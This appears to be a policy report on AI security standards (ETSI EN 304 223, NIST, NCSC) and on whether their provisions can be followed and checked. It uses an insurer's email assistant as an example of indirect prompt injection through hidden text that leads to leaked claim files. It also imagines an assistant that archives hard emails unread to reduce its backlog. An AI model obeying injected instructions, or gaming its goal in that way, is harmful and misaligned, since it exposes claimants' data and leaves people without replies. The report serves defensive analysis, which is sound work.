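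Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach because it was the most developed in 2023. That advice is out of date for the email assistant, because the European lifecycle standard is finished while NIST is still working on its controls for agents. The insurer would do better to start with the taxonomy to understand the attack, then choose controls that interrupt it, and use the lifecycle standard to give each control an owner and a date.

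### What gets lost in a mapping

Companies that follow several frameworks often keep a spreadsheet that maps one onto another so they can reuse evidence, but the entries rarely match exactly. For example, provision 5.1.2-6 of the European standard and control AC-06 both limit the assistant's permissions, but only the provision also requires a risk assessment of them. An insurer that reuses its AC-06 evidence for the European standard therefore still needs evidence of that risk assessment.

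Some mappings also lose detail. ETSI maps its five phases to the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. Secure design and secure development both go into one stage, "design and development", which then contains 57 of the 72 provisions. A manager who sees only the international stages can't tell whether a task in that stage belongs before or after the team starts building.

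Mapping attacks to defences is harder still. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of security professionals at 325 companies about MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Although 81% of the companies used it, only 57% of respondents found it helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools. 45% said it didn't work well with their security products, and 43% had trouble matching recorded events to its techniques. MITRE has since helped to link ATT&CK to the SP 800-53 controls, but the links don't show whether a control works against a given technique on a particular company's system.

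For the email assistant, the riskiest row in the spreadsheet would be the one that maps indirect prompt injection to SI-10 and marks it "implemented". That entry is true, because the insurer has a filter, but it omits the 100 emails and the warning that no current mitigation offers full protection. The row would be much more useful with an extra column for the filter's test results and what the assistant can still do when the filter fails.

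## What do the frameworks leave out?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that a security standard for AI has to establish which parts of a system need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate. Government agencies cover the parts and the threats in detail but rarely state how much protection is enough. They also hardly mention some problems, such as staff using unapproved chatbots.

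### Acceptable risk and priorities

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 of EN 304 223 requires system operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, but lets them consider "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An operator with a high risk tolerance and a small budget can therefore comply while doing very little.

Most of the harm also falls on people other than the operator. Suppose it would cost the insurer £40,000 a year to split its email assistant into a model that reads and a model that acts. Without the split, the insurer expects leaks to cost it £10,000 a year in complaints and staff time, while the claimants whose diagnoses leak suffer harm worth £100,000. The split is worthwhile overall, but an insurer that counts only its own losses will keep the cheaper design.

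Data protection law reduces this problem by making the insurer liable for some of the claimants' losses, and ETSI reminds readers that they can have duties under it. The law helps less when the harm doesn't involve personal data, for example when an attacker makes the assistant tell customers that their policies don't cover them. ETSI could have required operators to write down how much risk they accept, who approved it, and who would be hurt by a failure. Each organisation could still choose its own level of risk.

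ETSI doesn't rank the provisions either, beyond separating the 49 requirements from the recommendations. Tailoring AI security training to each employee's role is a requirement with the same standing as limiting the system's permissions. A small firm that can afford only one of them this year should almost certainly limit the permissions, but it would have to work that out for itself.

Most of the frameworks don't prioritize their safeguards. The main exception is NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which uses three levels of priority. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and ranks its proposals by cost-effectiveness, with setting security standards in seventh place, but it ranks projects for the whole field rather than safeguards for one company. The agencies could fairly reply that ranking safeguards requires evidence of which ones prevent the most harm for the money, and that little of it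 exists for AI yet.

### Problems with no known solution

On 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted its standard, the UK's NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article explains why prompt injection may never have a complete fix and compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that does have one.

SQL injection succeeds when a website's program pastes text a visitor types, such as a surname, directly into a database command. The standard fix, a *parameterised query*, sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database treats the surname as something to look up, no matter what it contains.

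Current language models have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Mitigations such as marking an email as untrusted try to add a distinction that the models lack. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. This expert judgement is about current models and may not hold for future ones.

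The article usefully corrects NIST's overlay outline, which compares prompt injection to SQL injection. Security staff who accept that comparison may expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. David C warns against lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products whose makers claim they "stop" prompt injection.

The alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its special privileges by someone who has fewer. Designers should therefore ask how much damage an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. A stranger can't search the insurer's claim files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The two-model design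 described earlier follows this rule.

David C suggests that a task may not be a good use of a language model if the remaining risk is too high. EN 304 223 has no equivalent provision. The closest is 5.1.2-1, which requires an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system to document the need for it, the security risks and the planned mitigations, but ETSI doesn't say that any finding should end the project.

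Provision 5.1.3-2 requires a developer who can't resolve a threat to tell the system operator, who must then tell end-users. For the malicious email, the end-users are claims staff, who can't see white text. The people whose diagnoses the assistant might disclose don't use it, so the provision doesn't require the insurer to tell them anything.

David C based the article's advice on the earlier version of ETSI's standard, so it works as a supplement. The article goes further than the standard on logging, suggesting that operators may need to record the model's full input and output and watch for failed attempts to use tools, which can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. An agency can publish an article like this much faster than a committee can revise a standard, but a supplier's promise to follow the standard doesn't cover the article's advice.

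The NCSC also has a separate publication for unsolved problems, the Research Problem Book. It published the book in March 2020 to show what kinds of research it was working on, and added a chapter on AI in October 2026. The book is helpful for researchers, but a company working through the UK Code has little reason to look there.

The UK government has paid for research into the gaps as well. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* summarises a review that the government commissioned. The team used data-driven methods to identify more than 9,100 sources published since 2020, and found five areas that need more work, with AI agents as a further emerging concern. Three of the five match things that ETSI already requires:

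| Requirement in EN 304 223 | What the Lancaster team says needs more work |
|---|---|
| Check and clean data (5.2.1-4.1) | Methods to formally guarantee or verify the integrity of data |
| Assess the AI-specific risks of outside components (5.1.2-4) | Understanding how others develop and train their models, and what this means for security |
| Securely dispose of models and data (5.5.1-1 and 5.5.1-2) | Ways to decommission AI systems safely |

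The other two areas are the infrastructure that generative and agentic AI runs on, and the risks that end users create or face when they rely on false or malicious outputs.

A lack of research doesn't prove that a task is hard. There may be few papers about deleting a file of weights because it is easy. Verifying the integrity of training data is hard, as the insurer's poisoned photographs show. The NCSC has acknowledged the wider problem in a paper on attacks against machine learning. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the agency found that the specialised mitigations these weaknesses often require "are not yet mature or widely deployed". ETSI could have marked the provisions that depend on such mitigations, so that readers would know where compliance may not be enough.

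### The strength of the attacker

Under ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4.2, developers whose training data or model weights could be confidential "shall put proportionate protections in place". ETSI doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to. The standard could be the price of the model, the damage a thief could do with it, or the skill of the likely thief.

These can lead to very different answers. The insurer's fraud detector might sell for very little, but fraudsters with a stolen copy could test forged photographs on it until some passed, with no query limit and without the insurer seeing.

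The research organisation RAND took a more concrete approach in 2024, proposing five security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The lowest should stop amateurs, the middle one should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the highest should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The insurer might choose the middle level for its detector, while a laboratory with one of the world's most capable models would need a higher level.

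A scale like this lets buyers ask a laboratory which attackers its protections are designed to stop. The insurer may learn more from that question than from asking whether the protections are proportionate, because any laboratory will say they are.

The best argument for "proportionate" is that ETSI's standard covers organisations of every size, and a single fixed level of security would be too expensive for a small firm or too weak for a leading laboratory. Setting several levels, with advice on which systems need which, would also address this problem. NIST's taxonomy provides some of the terms needed to define those levels, because it classifies attackers by their knowledge and capabilities, but it doesn't specify which attackers a given system should withstand.

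RAND's levels have a narrower purpose than the standard because they concern the theft of model weights. They wouldn't help against the malicious email, whose sender needs no special skill and doesn't steal the model.

### Staff who use AI tools without approval

A claims handler at an insurer might paste an injury letter into a free chatbot to get a summary. Even if the insurer's own assistant is secure, the claimant's diagnosis would then be on another company's servers. Researchers call this *shadow AI*, after "shadow IT", the older term for technology that staff use without their employer's knowledge.

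*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. UpGuard sells security products, so it benefits from high figures, but even half those rates would be a serious problem.

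The paper identifies ten ways AI causes failures of cyber governance in public bodies, based on a review of research literature and official documents. It then compares these with the text of five frameworks: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, and COBIT, a framework for governing an organisation's IT.

They gave a "full" rating for explicit controls or accountability structures, "partial" for general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" where they found nothing relevant. Here is how many of the five frameworks received each rating:

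| Cause of failure | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt AI faster than institutions can change their rules ("speed asymmetry") | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No department is responsible for how staff use AI ("governance vacuum") | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Procurement rules ignore AI-specific risks | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Security teams are too small for the extra work | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Analysts receive too many false alarms | 0 | 0 | 5 |
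| AI suppliers expose their customers to attack | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Staff use unapproved AI tools | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Data goes to countries where it shouldn't | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nobody can explain the AI's decisions | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Staff know too little about AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 23 | 21 |

Only six of the 50 ratings are "full", but the ratings for shadow AI look too harsh by the authors' own definitions. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists monitoring of staff activity and technology use as an outcome, and ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on filtering access to websites. Neither mentions chatbots, but an organisation could adapt both, so they should count as "partial". The authors also place a ministry whose staff adopt consumer AI outside the scope of ISO/IEC 42001, although that standard covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

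The paper has other inconsistencies. Salahuddin and colleagues say an "Explain function" in NIST's AI framework fully covers explainability, but their own list of the framework's four functions doesn't include it. They also describe the governance vacuum as "unaddressed" by all five frameworks, although they rated all five as partial on it. They call the ratings analytical judgements and plan to validate the typology with experts. Until then, the table is a reasonable list of topics to check, but its totals can't safely be treated as measurements.

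EN 304 223 isn't among the five frameworks, but it has much the same gap. Most of its duties fall on the organisation that develops or deploys a system, and the insurer did neither with the free chatbot. The insurer must keep an inventory of its assets, but it can't list a tool it doesn't know about. The most relevant provision is 5.2.1-4, which requires end-users, among others, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. ETSI counts employees who use AI for any purpose as end-users, so the claims handler has arguably broken this rule, probably without knowing it existed.

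Shadow AI is mostly an ordinary data-handling problem, and organisations already have policies, training and web filters for that. Giving staff an approved assistant would probably help too, because they would have less reason to look elsewhere. But if the insurer follows the six agencies' advice and restricts its agents to low-risk tasks, staff may be tempted to take sensitive work to an unapproved tool, where it has no controls.

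### Harm from a system's own actions

Agencies wrote most of this guidance to protect AI systems from attackers, but a system can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. For example, an insurer might tell its assistant to reduce the number of unanswered emails, and the assistant might start archiving the complicated ones unread. No data would leak, but people with serious injuries might wait months for a reply.

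EN 304 223 covers part of this. It requires developers and system operators to design for system failure as well as attacks, and to have an incident plan. But the provisions most likely to reveal the archiving are only recommendations. Operators "should" analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, and organisations "should" make human oversight possible. ETSI gives data poisoning and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives) as examples of what might cause unexpected behaviour. The assistant's behaviour comes instead from a badly chosen goal.

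The focus on attackers also affects what ETSI requires of test environments. Developers must keep separate environments for development and tuning, with technical controls and least privilege. ETSI says this is to keep non-public training data inside them, and it doesn't discuss what a model might do to systems outside. In October 2026, after incidents that summer, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre issued voluntary advice on securing the environments where companies test AI models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

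There are good reasons to keep security and safety guidance separate. Security teams know about attackers, but they may not be the right people to decide what goal an email assistant should have. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the 2026 joint guidance on agents already cover failures without an attacker. Separation works less well in a firm that has a security team but nobody responsible for AI safety, because following each document may seem to be somebody else's job.

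Many safeguards work against both kinds of harm, so the gap is smaller in practice than on paper. If the assistant can't archive an unread email without an employee's approval, it matters much less whether a malicious sender or a badly chosen target led it to try.

### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Once people have copies, the developer can't change them or take them back.

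If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, the laboratory that built it can replace the model at once for every customer who uses it through the laboratory's own service. But if the insurer has downloaded the weights, the laboratory can only publish a corrected version and hope the insurer notices.

Switching to the new version can also take more work than updating ordinary open-source software. If the insurer fine-tuned the old model on its letters, it will have to fine-tune the new one and repeat its tests. Some organisations will put this off for months or never do it. Meanwhile, attackers can keep a copy of the flawed version and practise on it.

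ETSI acknowledges that some of the provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models. It doesn't list them, and refers readers to a separate technical report. Some are fairly easy to pick out, and a few others become more important:

| Duty of the developer | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Protect confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2) | The weights are no longer confidential |
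| Apply controls to a query interface offered to customers (5.2.2-2) | Users can run the model on their own computers and avoid the controls |
| Notify system operators of security updates (5.4.1-1) | The developer may not know who they are |
| Publish hashes of model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Hashes become more useful, because copies may circulate on many sites |
| Test before release (5.2.5-1) | Testing matters more, because the developer can't correct existing copies |

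ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible", but this doesn't help much with open-weight models, because developers usually can't get everyone to install the updates they publish.

The main reply is that responsibility passes with the weights, so an insurer that fine-tunes a downloaded model takes on a developer's duties as well as a system operator's. Having its own copy also gives the insurer some protection, because the laboratory can't break the assistant with an unexpected update.

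This works for an organisation with the staff to do it, but it conflicts with the rule on providers in the 2023 joint guidelines. ETSI could have asked developers to test more strictly before publishing weights, keep a public page for security notices, and state how long they will provide support. None of these would require the developer to control every copy.

### The defence of a general baseline

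The agencies' broader defence is that they never meant a baseline to cover everything. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the UK government's proposed Code as setting "baseline security requirements for all AI technologies". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition of the 2023 guidelines says readers should use them alongside established practice in cybersecurity, risk management and incident response. The NCSC likewise builds on its existing expertise "rather than treating AI as an isolated technology", according to *Securing the age of AI*, an interview published by BCS, the professional body for IT.

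There are good reasons to leave these questions unanswered. A document that answered them all would be very long, go out of date quickly, and probably put off the small firms that most need help. The agencies also direct readers to more detailed publications. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to ETSI reports, the EU AI Act, the data protection regulator's AI toolkit and the NCSC's machine learning principles, among others. ETSI's standard lists 25 references.

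The strength of the defence depends on what those references cover. Useful guidance on shadow AI and on failures without an attacker exists elsewhere. RAND's levels would be an obvious source on how capable the attacker is, but they aren't among the 25 references.

ETSI says it lists relevant publications at the start of each principle, but it lists none for principle 10, on communicating with users, or principle 13, on disposal. Principle 11, on security updates, has only one, a 2020 document on auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator. That document is unlikely to help a developer whose model is already on thousands of computers. Principle 3, on threats, refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although NIST had published a newer edition months before ETSI adopted the standard.

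ETSI also states that the references "are not required for conformance", so the insurer's software supplier could meet every requirement in EN 304 223 without opening any of them. If the insurer wants the assistant to lose access to claim files whenever it reads a stranger's email, the insurer will have to write that into the contract.

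## Is the advice specific enough to follow and to check?

To comply with a provision, the insurer's staff have to know what to do. Somebody outside the insurer also has to be able to check that compliance before a customer can rely on it. *Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) studied whether advice on securing internet-connected devices, such as cameras and door locks, is specific enough to follow, and found that most of it didn't tell manufacturers what to do. The paper's method is meant for security advice in general, so a reader can also try it on the European AI standard.

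### Outcomes, principles and practices

Barrera and colleagues, who work at Carleton University in Canada, argue that writers of security advice often mix up three things:

- An *outcome* is a goal, such as having strong passwords.
- A *principle* is a general rule that experience has shown to improve security, such as least privilege.
- A *practice* is a specific means of reaching an outcome, such as rejecting any password shorter than eight characters.

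A practice is *actionable* if it involves a known, unambiguous sequence of steps that the intended reader understands how to carry out. This depends on the reader, because instructions that are clear to a cryptographer may be useless to a company that makes light bulbs. Instead of spelling out every step, the advice can name a software library and the right settings, or link to a document with the details.

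A practice can be actionable however much time, work or money it takes. One with 300 clear steps that takes 14 years would still be actionable, although hardly anyone would adopt it.

Under this definition, advice can't be a practice if nobody yet knows how to achieve the outcome it calls for. Advice to make a language model immune to prompt injection therefore doesn't qualify, however carefully it is worded.

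### The eleven questions

At first, two of the authors read each piece of advice and chose a category for it directly. They agreed on only 30–40% of the items, so they built a decision tree of yes/no questions:

| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the advice clear and about one thing? | If not, it is "not useful" |
| 2. Does it arguably help security? | If not, it is beyond the scope of security |
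| 3. Is it more about a goal than how to reach it? | If so, it is an outcome |
| 4. Does it suggest a technique, tool or specific rule? | If not, skip to question 9 |
| 5. Does it describe or imply steps to take? | If so, it is actionable; if not, it is an incompletely specified practice |
| 6. Could someone do it with reasonable resources? | If not, it is infeasible |
| 7. Is it meant for the end-user? | If so, it is a practice for end-users |
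| 8. Is it meant for a security expert? | If not, it is a practice for IT specialists |
| 9. Is it a general policy, practice or procedure? | If so, it is too general to be actionable |
| 10. Is it a broad approach or a security property? | If so, it is a principle |
| 11. Does it relate to design? | If so, it is a design principle |

Question 5 is the most important. The advice "Encrypt stored passwords", for example, names a technique but fails this question because it doesn't say how to encrypt them. Barrera and colleagues say that naming an encryption algorithm and its mode of operation would fix this. When a question could reasonably be answered either way, the person sorting the advice can follow both branches and record two categories.

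### What the study found

The UK government collected advice from 49 organisations while preparing a code of practice for connected devices. Barrera and colleagues removed duplicates from this advice, which left 1,013 items from 69 documents. They judged 320 of the items (32%) actionable.

Even the actionable advice was often hard to use. Of the 320 items, 214 needed a security expert on at least one reading, and only three were for end-users. Manufacturers could carry out 284 of the items before selling the device, so they need to understand the advice, but many don't employ security experts.

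Another 259 items were "not useful", 140 of them because they covered several topics at once. One item, for instance, included encrypting communications, revoking certificates, key sizes, and cloud server settings.

The UK government presented the 13 guidelines in its own code as "practical steps". In a less formal check, Barrera and colleagues found that only one, "No default passwords", was actionable. The guideline on communicating securely was more typical. It asks manufacturers to encrypt sensitive data in a way "appropriate to the properties of the technology and usage", so each manufacturer has to work out what is appropriate. The UK later turned some of the 13 guidelines into law.

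The 68% is less precise than it looks because one author sorted the whole set. In the final trial before that, all three authors sorted the same 20 items, and the three pairs agreed on 16, 15 and 13 of them, a mean of 73%. They counted some slightly different answers as agreement, for example when one author thought a practice needed a security expert and another thought an IT specialist could do it.

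The result also depends on how the categories are defined. In *Best Practices for IoT Security*, a preliminary version of the study, Bellman and van Oorschot (2020) sorted almost the same items using a simpler scheme with different definitions, and concluded that 91% were outcomes rather than practices.

The later study counted an item with two categories as actionable if either category was, which favoured the advice. But it counted the 140 items with several topics as not actionable, though some may have contained usable steps. Even if all 140 had counted as actionable, more than half of all the items would still have failed, so the finding that most of the advice wasn't actionable is more reliable than the exact percentage.

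Barrera and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced engineer can often work out the missing steps. For example, "Use a standard encryption algorithm" is enough for someone who knows which algorithms are standard. This defence of unspecific advice works for a large laboratory with a security team, but it is weaker for a standard like ETSI's, which is also meant for small firms.

### Advice you can follow and advice you can check

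Advice is *verifiable* if someone else can test whether the reader has followed it. Advice can be actionable without being verifiable, or verifiable without being actionable, and Barrera and colleagues give an example of each.

The first is a rule that all of the previous owner's personal information must be removed when a device changes hands. The rule doesn't explain how to do this, so it isn't actionable. But a tester can check the result by confirming that the parts of the memory meant for personal information contain only zeros.

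The second concerns stored passwords. A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. Before computing the hash, it adds random characters called a *salt*, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Advice to use a random salt of at least 32 bits is easy for a programmer to follow. But an outsider who sees only the hash can't tell how long the salt was or how the programmer chose it.

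Websites usually store the salt next to the hash, so an auditor with access to the database could at least measure the salt's length. Whether advice can be checked therefore depends partly on what the checker is allowed to see. With AI systems, that access is often limited. An insurer that rents a language model, for example, can send it questions but usually can't inspect the training data or the laboratory's internal records.

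### Six provisions of the European standard

When ETSI (2025) announced the first version of the standard, it called the standard "implementable" and its 72 provisions "trackable". An organisation can track numbered provisions, but it's less clear that it can follow them all or that anyone else can check whether it has.

The table below applies the questions to six provisions of EN 304 223. The answers are this report's own interpretation, which neither ETSI nor Barrera and colleagues have endorsed. The six provisions illustrate the range from specific to vague, so the results don't indicate how many of the 72 would pass.

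| Provision | Can the reader follow it? | Who could check it, and with what evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2: release hashes of shared model components | Probably; common tools can compute a hash, but the text names no algorithm | Anyone with the file, by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one |
| 5.2.2-4: implement and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Not from the text alone, which doesn't list what the policy should contain | Anyone, by looking for the policy; whether staff follow it takes a trial report or internal records |
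| 5.2.4-2.1: record the source and date of public training data ("should") | Yes | An auditor with the data and the records, by tracing a sample |
| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | No, this is an outcome | A tester can prove failure with one successful attack, but can't prove success |
| 5.2.1-4.2: put proportionate protections in place | No, it names no protection | An auditor can list the protections, but has nothing to compare them with |
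| 5.1.3-1.3: apply controls in line with risk tolerance | No, it names no control | An auditor can compare the controls with a written risk tolerance, if there is one |

The disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and what will happen when they do, is verifiable but not actionable. Barrera and colleagues didn't count a very similar guideline in the UK's device code as actionable. A customer can still find out in a few minutes whether the insurer has published a policy. It's harder to check that the insurer has "implemented" it, but a researcher could report a real flaw and see whether anyone replies, or an auditor could ask for the records of earlier reports.

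The provision on training data is the easiest to follow. For every photograph copied from a public website, the insurer records the page's address and the time of copying. An auditor could then ask to see the entries for 100 photographs from the training set and would easily see if any were missing. The auditor might not notice a false entry, because the page may have changed or disappeared since.

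A customer who buys the insurer's detector couldn't do the same check, because ETSI doesn't require developers to publish these records, or even to keep them in this form. Developers "shall" document where public training data came from, but recording each source and date is only a "should". That recommendation is the clearest of the six provisions, and the only one an organisation can ignore and still conform.

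The provision on withstanding attacks is the hardest to check, and it probably matters most to customers. One malicious email that extracts a claim file proves that the assistant has failed. If 1,000 malicious emails extract nothing, that is useful evidence about those emails, but an attacker may still write one that works. An assessor could reasonably ask which attacks the insurer tried and how often they worked, but the standard has no pass mark to compare the answer with.

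For the last two provisions, the auditor mostly checks paperwork. The insurer could choose its controls first and then write a risk tolerance to match them, so an auditor should ask when the risk tolerance was written and who approved it.

### Evidence that organisations don't have to produce

The ETSI standard also does little to ensure that a checker has good evidence. It requires developers to test systems before release and system operators to test them before deployment. It recommends, but does not require, independent testing and sharing the developer's test findings with system operators.

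The same is true of most monitoring, such as analysing logs, watching for changes in the system's performance, or tracking its internal states where that would help security.

The software company must tell the insurer about any threats it can't resolve. But it could test the claims assistant itself, keep the rest of its findings private and still meet the requirements on testing. The insurer would then do its own tests without knowing which attacks had worked before the company fixed the weaknesses. ETSI could have required independent testing for systems that handle medical details or can send money, and only recommended it for the rest, because a small firm may struggle to pay for it and there may not be enough qualified testers.

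### Can anyone show that a measure is necessary?

Even if the insurer could follow all 72 provisions and an auditor could check them, this wouldn't prove that the provisions had made the insurer more secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains why such proof is hard to get. A successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because an attack may still come.

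Let *Y* be the set of systems that will never suffer a certain bad outcome, such as a leak of claim files. Let *X* be the set of systems that use a certain measure, such as an input filter. There are two claims that someone might make about the measure:

- *The measure is sufficient.* Every system in *X* is also in *Y*. A single leak from a system with the filter would disprove this.
- *The measure is necessary.* Every system in *Y* is also in *X*. To disprove this, someone would have to find a system that has no filter and will never leak. Nobody can observe that, because "never" includes the future.

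The second claim is *unfalsifiable*, meaning no observation could prove it wrong. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary, because somebody could still guess the short one next week.

Claiming only that a measure "improves" security doesn't help much, because the claim is hard to check. Suppose companies with and without a filter suffer equally few leaks. A supporter could reply that the filter helps only in an emergency that hasn't happened yet, that attackers found an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a measure reduces it.

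A mathematical proof that a measure is necessary has the same problem, because it has to assume something about what attackers can do, and no observation can refute that assumption. Calling the measure a "best practice" avoids the problem only because that isn't a claim about results.

If a company meets all 49 of ETSI's requirements and still suffers a breach, the committee learns that the list isn't sufficient and can add another requirement. But no event could show that one of the 49 was unnecessary. Lists can still get shorter for other reasons. The UK government, for example, cut its provisions on testing after complaints that they were too prescriptive.

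Unfalsifiable claims are also hard to rank. If two measures rest on different assumptions about attackers, a small firm has to guess which assumptions are more plausible. This may be partly why ETSI doesn't rank its requirements.

In the worst case, the whole list becomes impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that remembering a strong, different password for each of 100 online accounts would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. The advice is reasonable for any one account, but hardly anyone could follow it for all 100.

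Filters, logs and access controls may still work, and Herley doesn't claim otherwise. He proposes stating the conditions in which a measure should make a visible difference. The insurer could predict, for example, that an assistant that can open only the sender's own claim will leak fewer files than one that can search the whole archive. It could then send both versions the same 1,000 emails with hidden instructions in a test environment. If both leaked the same number of files, the prediction would be wrong.

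A test like this also works when attacks are rare, because the insurer doesn't have to wait for one. The result would apply only to the kinds of email tested, but it would still give the insurer a reason to choose one measure over another. ETSI doesn't attach such predictions to its provisions.

### In defence of general wording

Writing provisions as outcomes makes sense for two reasons. First, attacks on AI change faster than standards do. If ETSI had required a particular filter in 2025, attackers might already have found a way round it, and companies would still have had to install it. A requirement to "withstand attacks" won't go out of date. Second, it applies equally to a photo detector and a chatbot, which need very different defences.

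Barrera and colleagues accept that details go out of date, so they suggest keeping the advice general and linking it to separate instructions, which the publisher can update more often. Bellman and van Oorschot likewise suggest adding examples of practices known to achieve each outcome. The references in EN 304 223 only partly do this. ETSI lists them by principle instead of by provision, and many are whole frameworks, so the reader still has to find the relevant page.

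A second defence is that an outcome doesn't need a prescribed method if someone can verify it. Barrera and colleagues agree that such outcomes can be a useful alternative to practices when the reader can find a method. One good example is "The model that reads outside emails cannot send anything." The software company could achieve this in several ways, and a tester could check it whichever one the company chose.

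This is a strong argument for outcomes in general, but it applies to only some of ETSI's, such as the published disclosure policy. It doesn't apply to "proportionate protections", because the tester wouldn't know what to test.

The third defence is that ETSI has published the missing details elsewhere. For each provision, its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) describes the risk and gives examples of suitable measures, usually with further references. ETSI wrote the guide for the first version of the standard, but the provisions have hardly changed since.

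The examples follow four imaginary cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a provider of a large language model, and a small organisation that releases an open-access model. The first two resemble the insurer's own systems.

### Testing the guide on "proportionate protections"

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 is a good test, because it's one of the vaguest of the six. Under this provision, ETSI gives no new examples and sends the reader back to those for 5.2.1-4, on protecting sensitive data. There, the fraud detection company does the following:

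1. It encrypts its stored data with AES-256 and its data in transit with TLS 1.3, which are both widely used encryption standards.
2. It gives access to the training data only to the staff and automated processes that need it, and requires strong authentication.
3. It sets up alerts for access to the training data, the model weights and the configuration files.

This list is a big improvement on the provision. An IT specialist at the insurer could start work on it tomorrow, and an auditor could check each item by looking at the settings.

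But the guide doesn't explain what "proportionate" means. Proportionate protections should differ between a small organisation that makes a model for legal work and a technology company that sells access to a large model. For access controls, ETSI's entry for both is "Same as in the ML Fraud Detection example". The advice on encryption and alerts varies a little more, but ETSI doesn't connect the differences to the value of the model or the skill of the likely thief. The insurer would know how to protect its detector, but couldn't tell whether those protections were enough.

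The guide is more helpful on some other provisions. For hashes, it gives SHA-256 as an example algorithm, which settles the one doubt about whether a developer could follow that provision. It also suggests that the small organisation publish the hashes on its own website and in its code repository, as well as on the site where people download the model. An intruder would then have to change the hash in several places.

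For its disclosure policy, the small organisation publishes an email address and promises to respond within 48 hours. A customer can check that promise by reporting a flaw and timing the reply.

The guide's advice on withstanding attacks is to document each standard control and link it to specific tests. An assessor could review that documentation, but the guide still sets no threshold for passing. Its advice on chatbots is less reliable because it presents input validation as a way to "prevent" prompt injection, and the NCSC's later article gives good reasons to doubt that anything can prevent it.

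Some of the guide's wording is also flexible. For example, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

The main weakness of this defence is that nobody has to use the guide. ETSI says organisations can meet the provisions in other ways, and it leaves how to verify conformity outside the guide's scope. If an auditor finds that the insurer has no alerts on its model weights, the insurer can reply that the alerts were only an example. The auditor would then have to decide whether the insurer's other protections were good enough, guided only by the word "proportionate".

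## Can certification or automated checks make the advice verifiable?

The UK has already turned voluntary security advice for internet-connected devices into testable law. The UK started with a code of practice, ETSI wrote a European standard and a set of tests, and Parliament made a small part of the code compulsory. AI guidance has started to follow the same process, but most of the tests are still missing.

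### What became law for connected devices

The UK government's *Government response to the Secure by Design informal consultation* introduced the 13 device guidelines in 2018 and called them "outcome-focused". Manufacturers were slow to adopt them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. ETSI based a standard, EN 303 645, on the guidelines and then published a test specification, TS 103 701. The specification, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), defines test cases and assessment criteria for each provision of the standard.

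In these tests, the manufacturer first declares which provisions its device meets and describes how. A laboratory then assesses the description and checks the device against it. For passwords, the laboratory might read how the factory generates them, then check whether the passwords on real devices match that description. The manufacturer can choose its method but has to describe it in enough detail for someone else to test.

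The law covers much less than the tests. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act received Royal Assent in December 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. There are three:

| Guideline in the 2018 code | What the law requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | No universal default or easily guessable passwords | Compare several devices and study how the factory sets passwords |
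| Implement a vulnerability disclosure policy | Publish how to report security issues | Look for the information |
| Keep software updated | Publish the minimum period for security updates | Look for the information |

The guideline in the third row changed the most when it became law. It was about keeping software updated, but the law requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide updates, so a manufacturer that promises only a short period of support can still comply.

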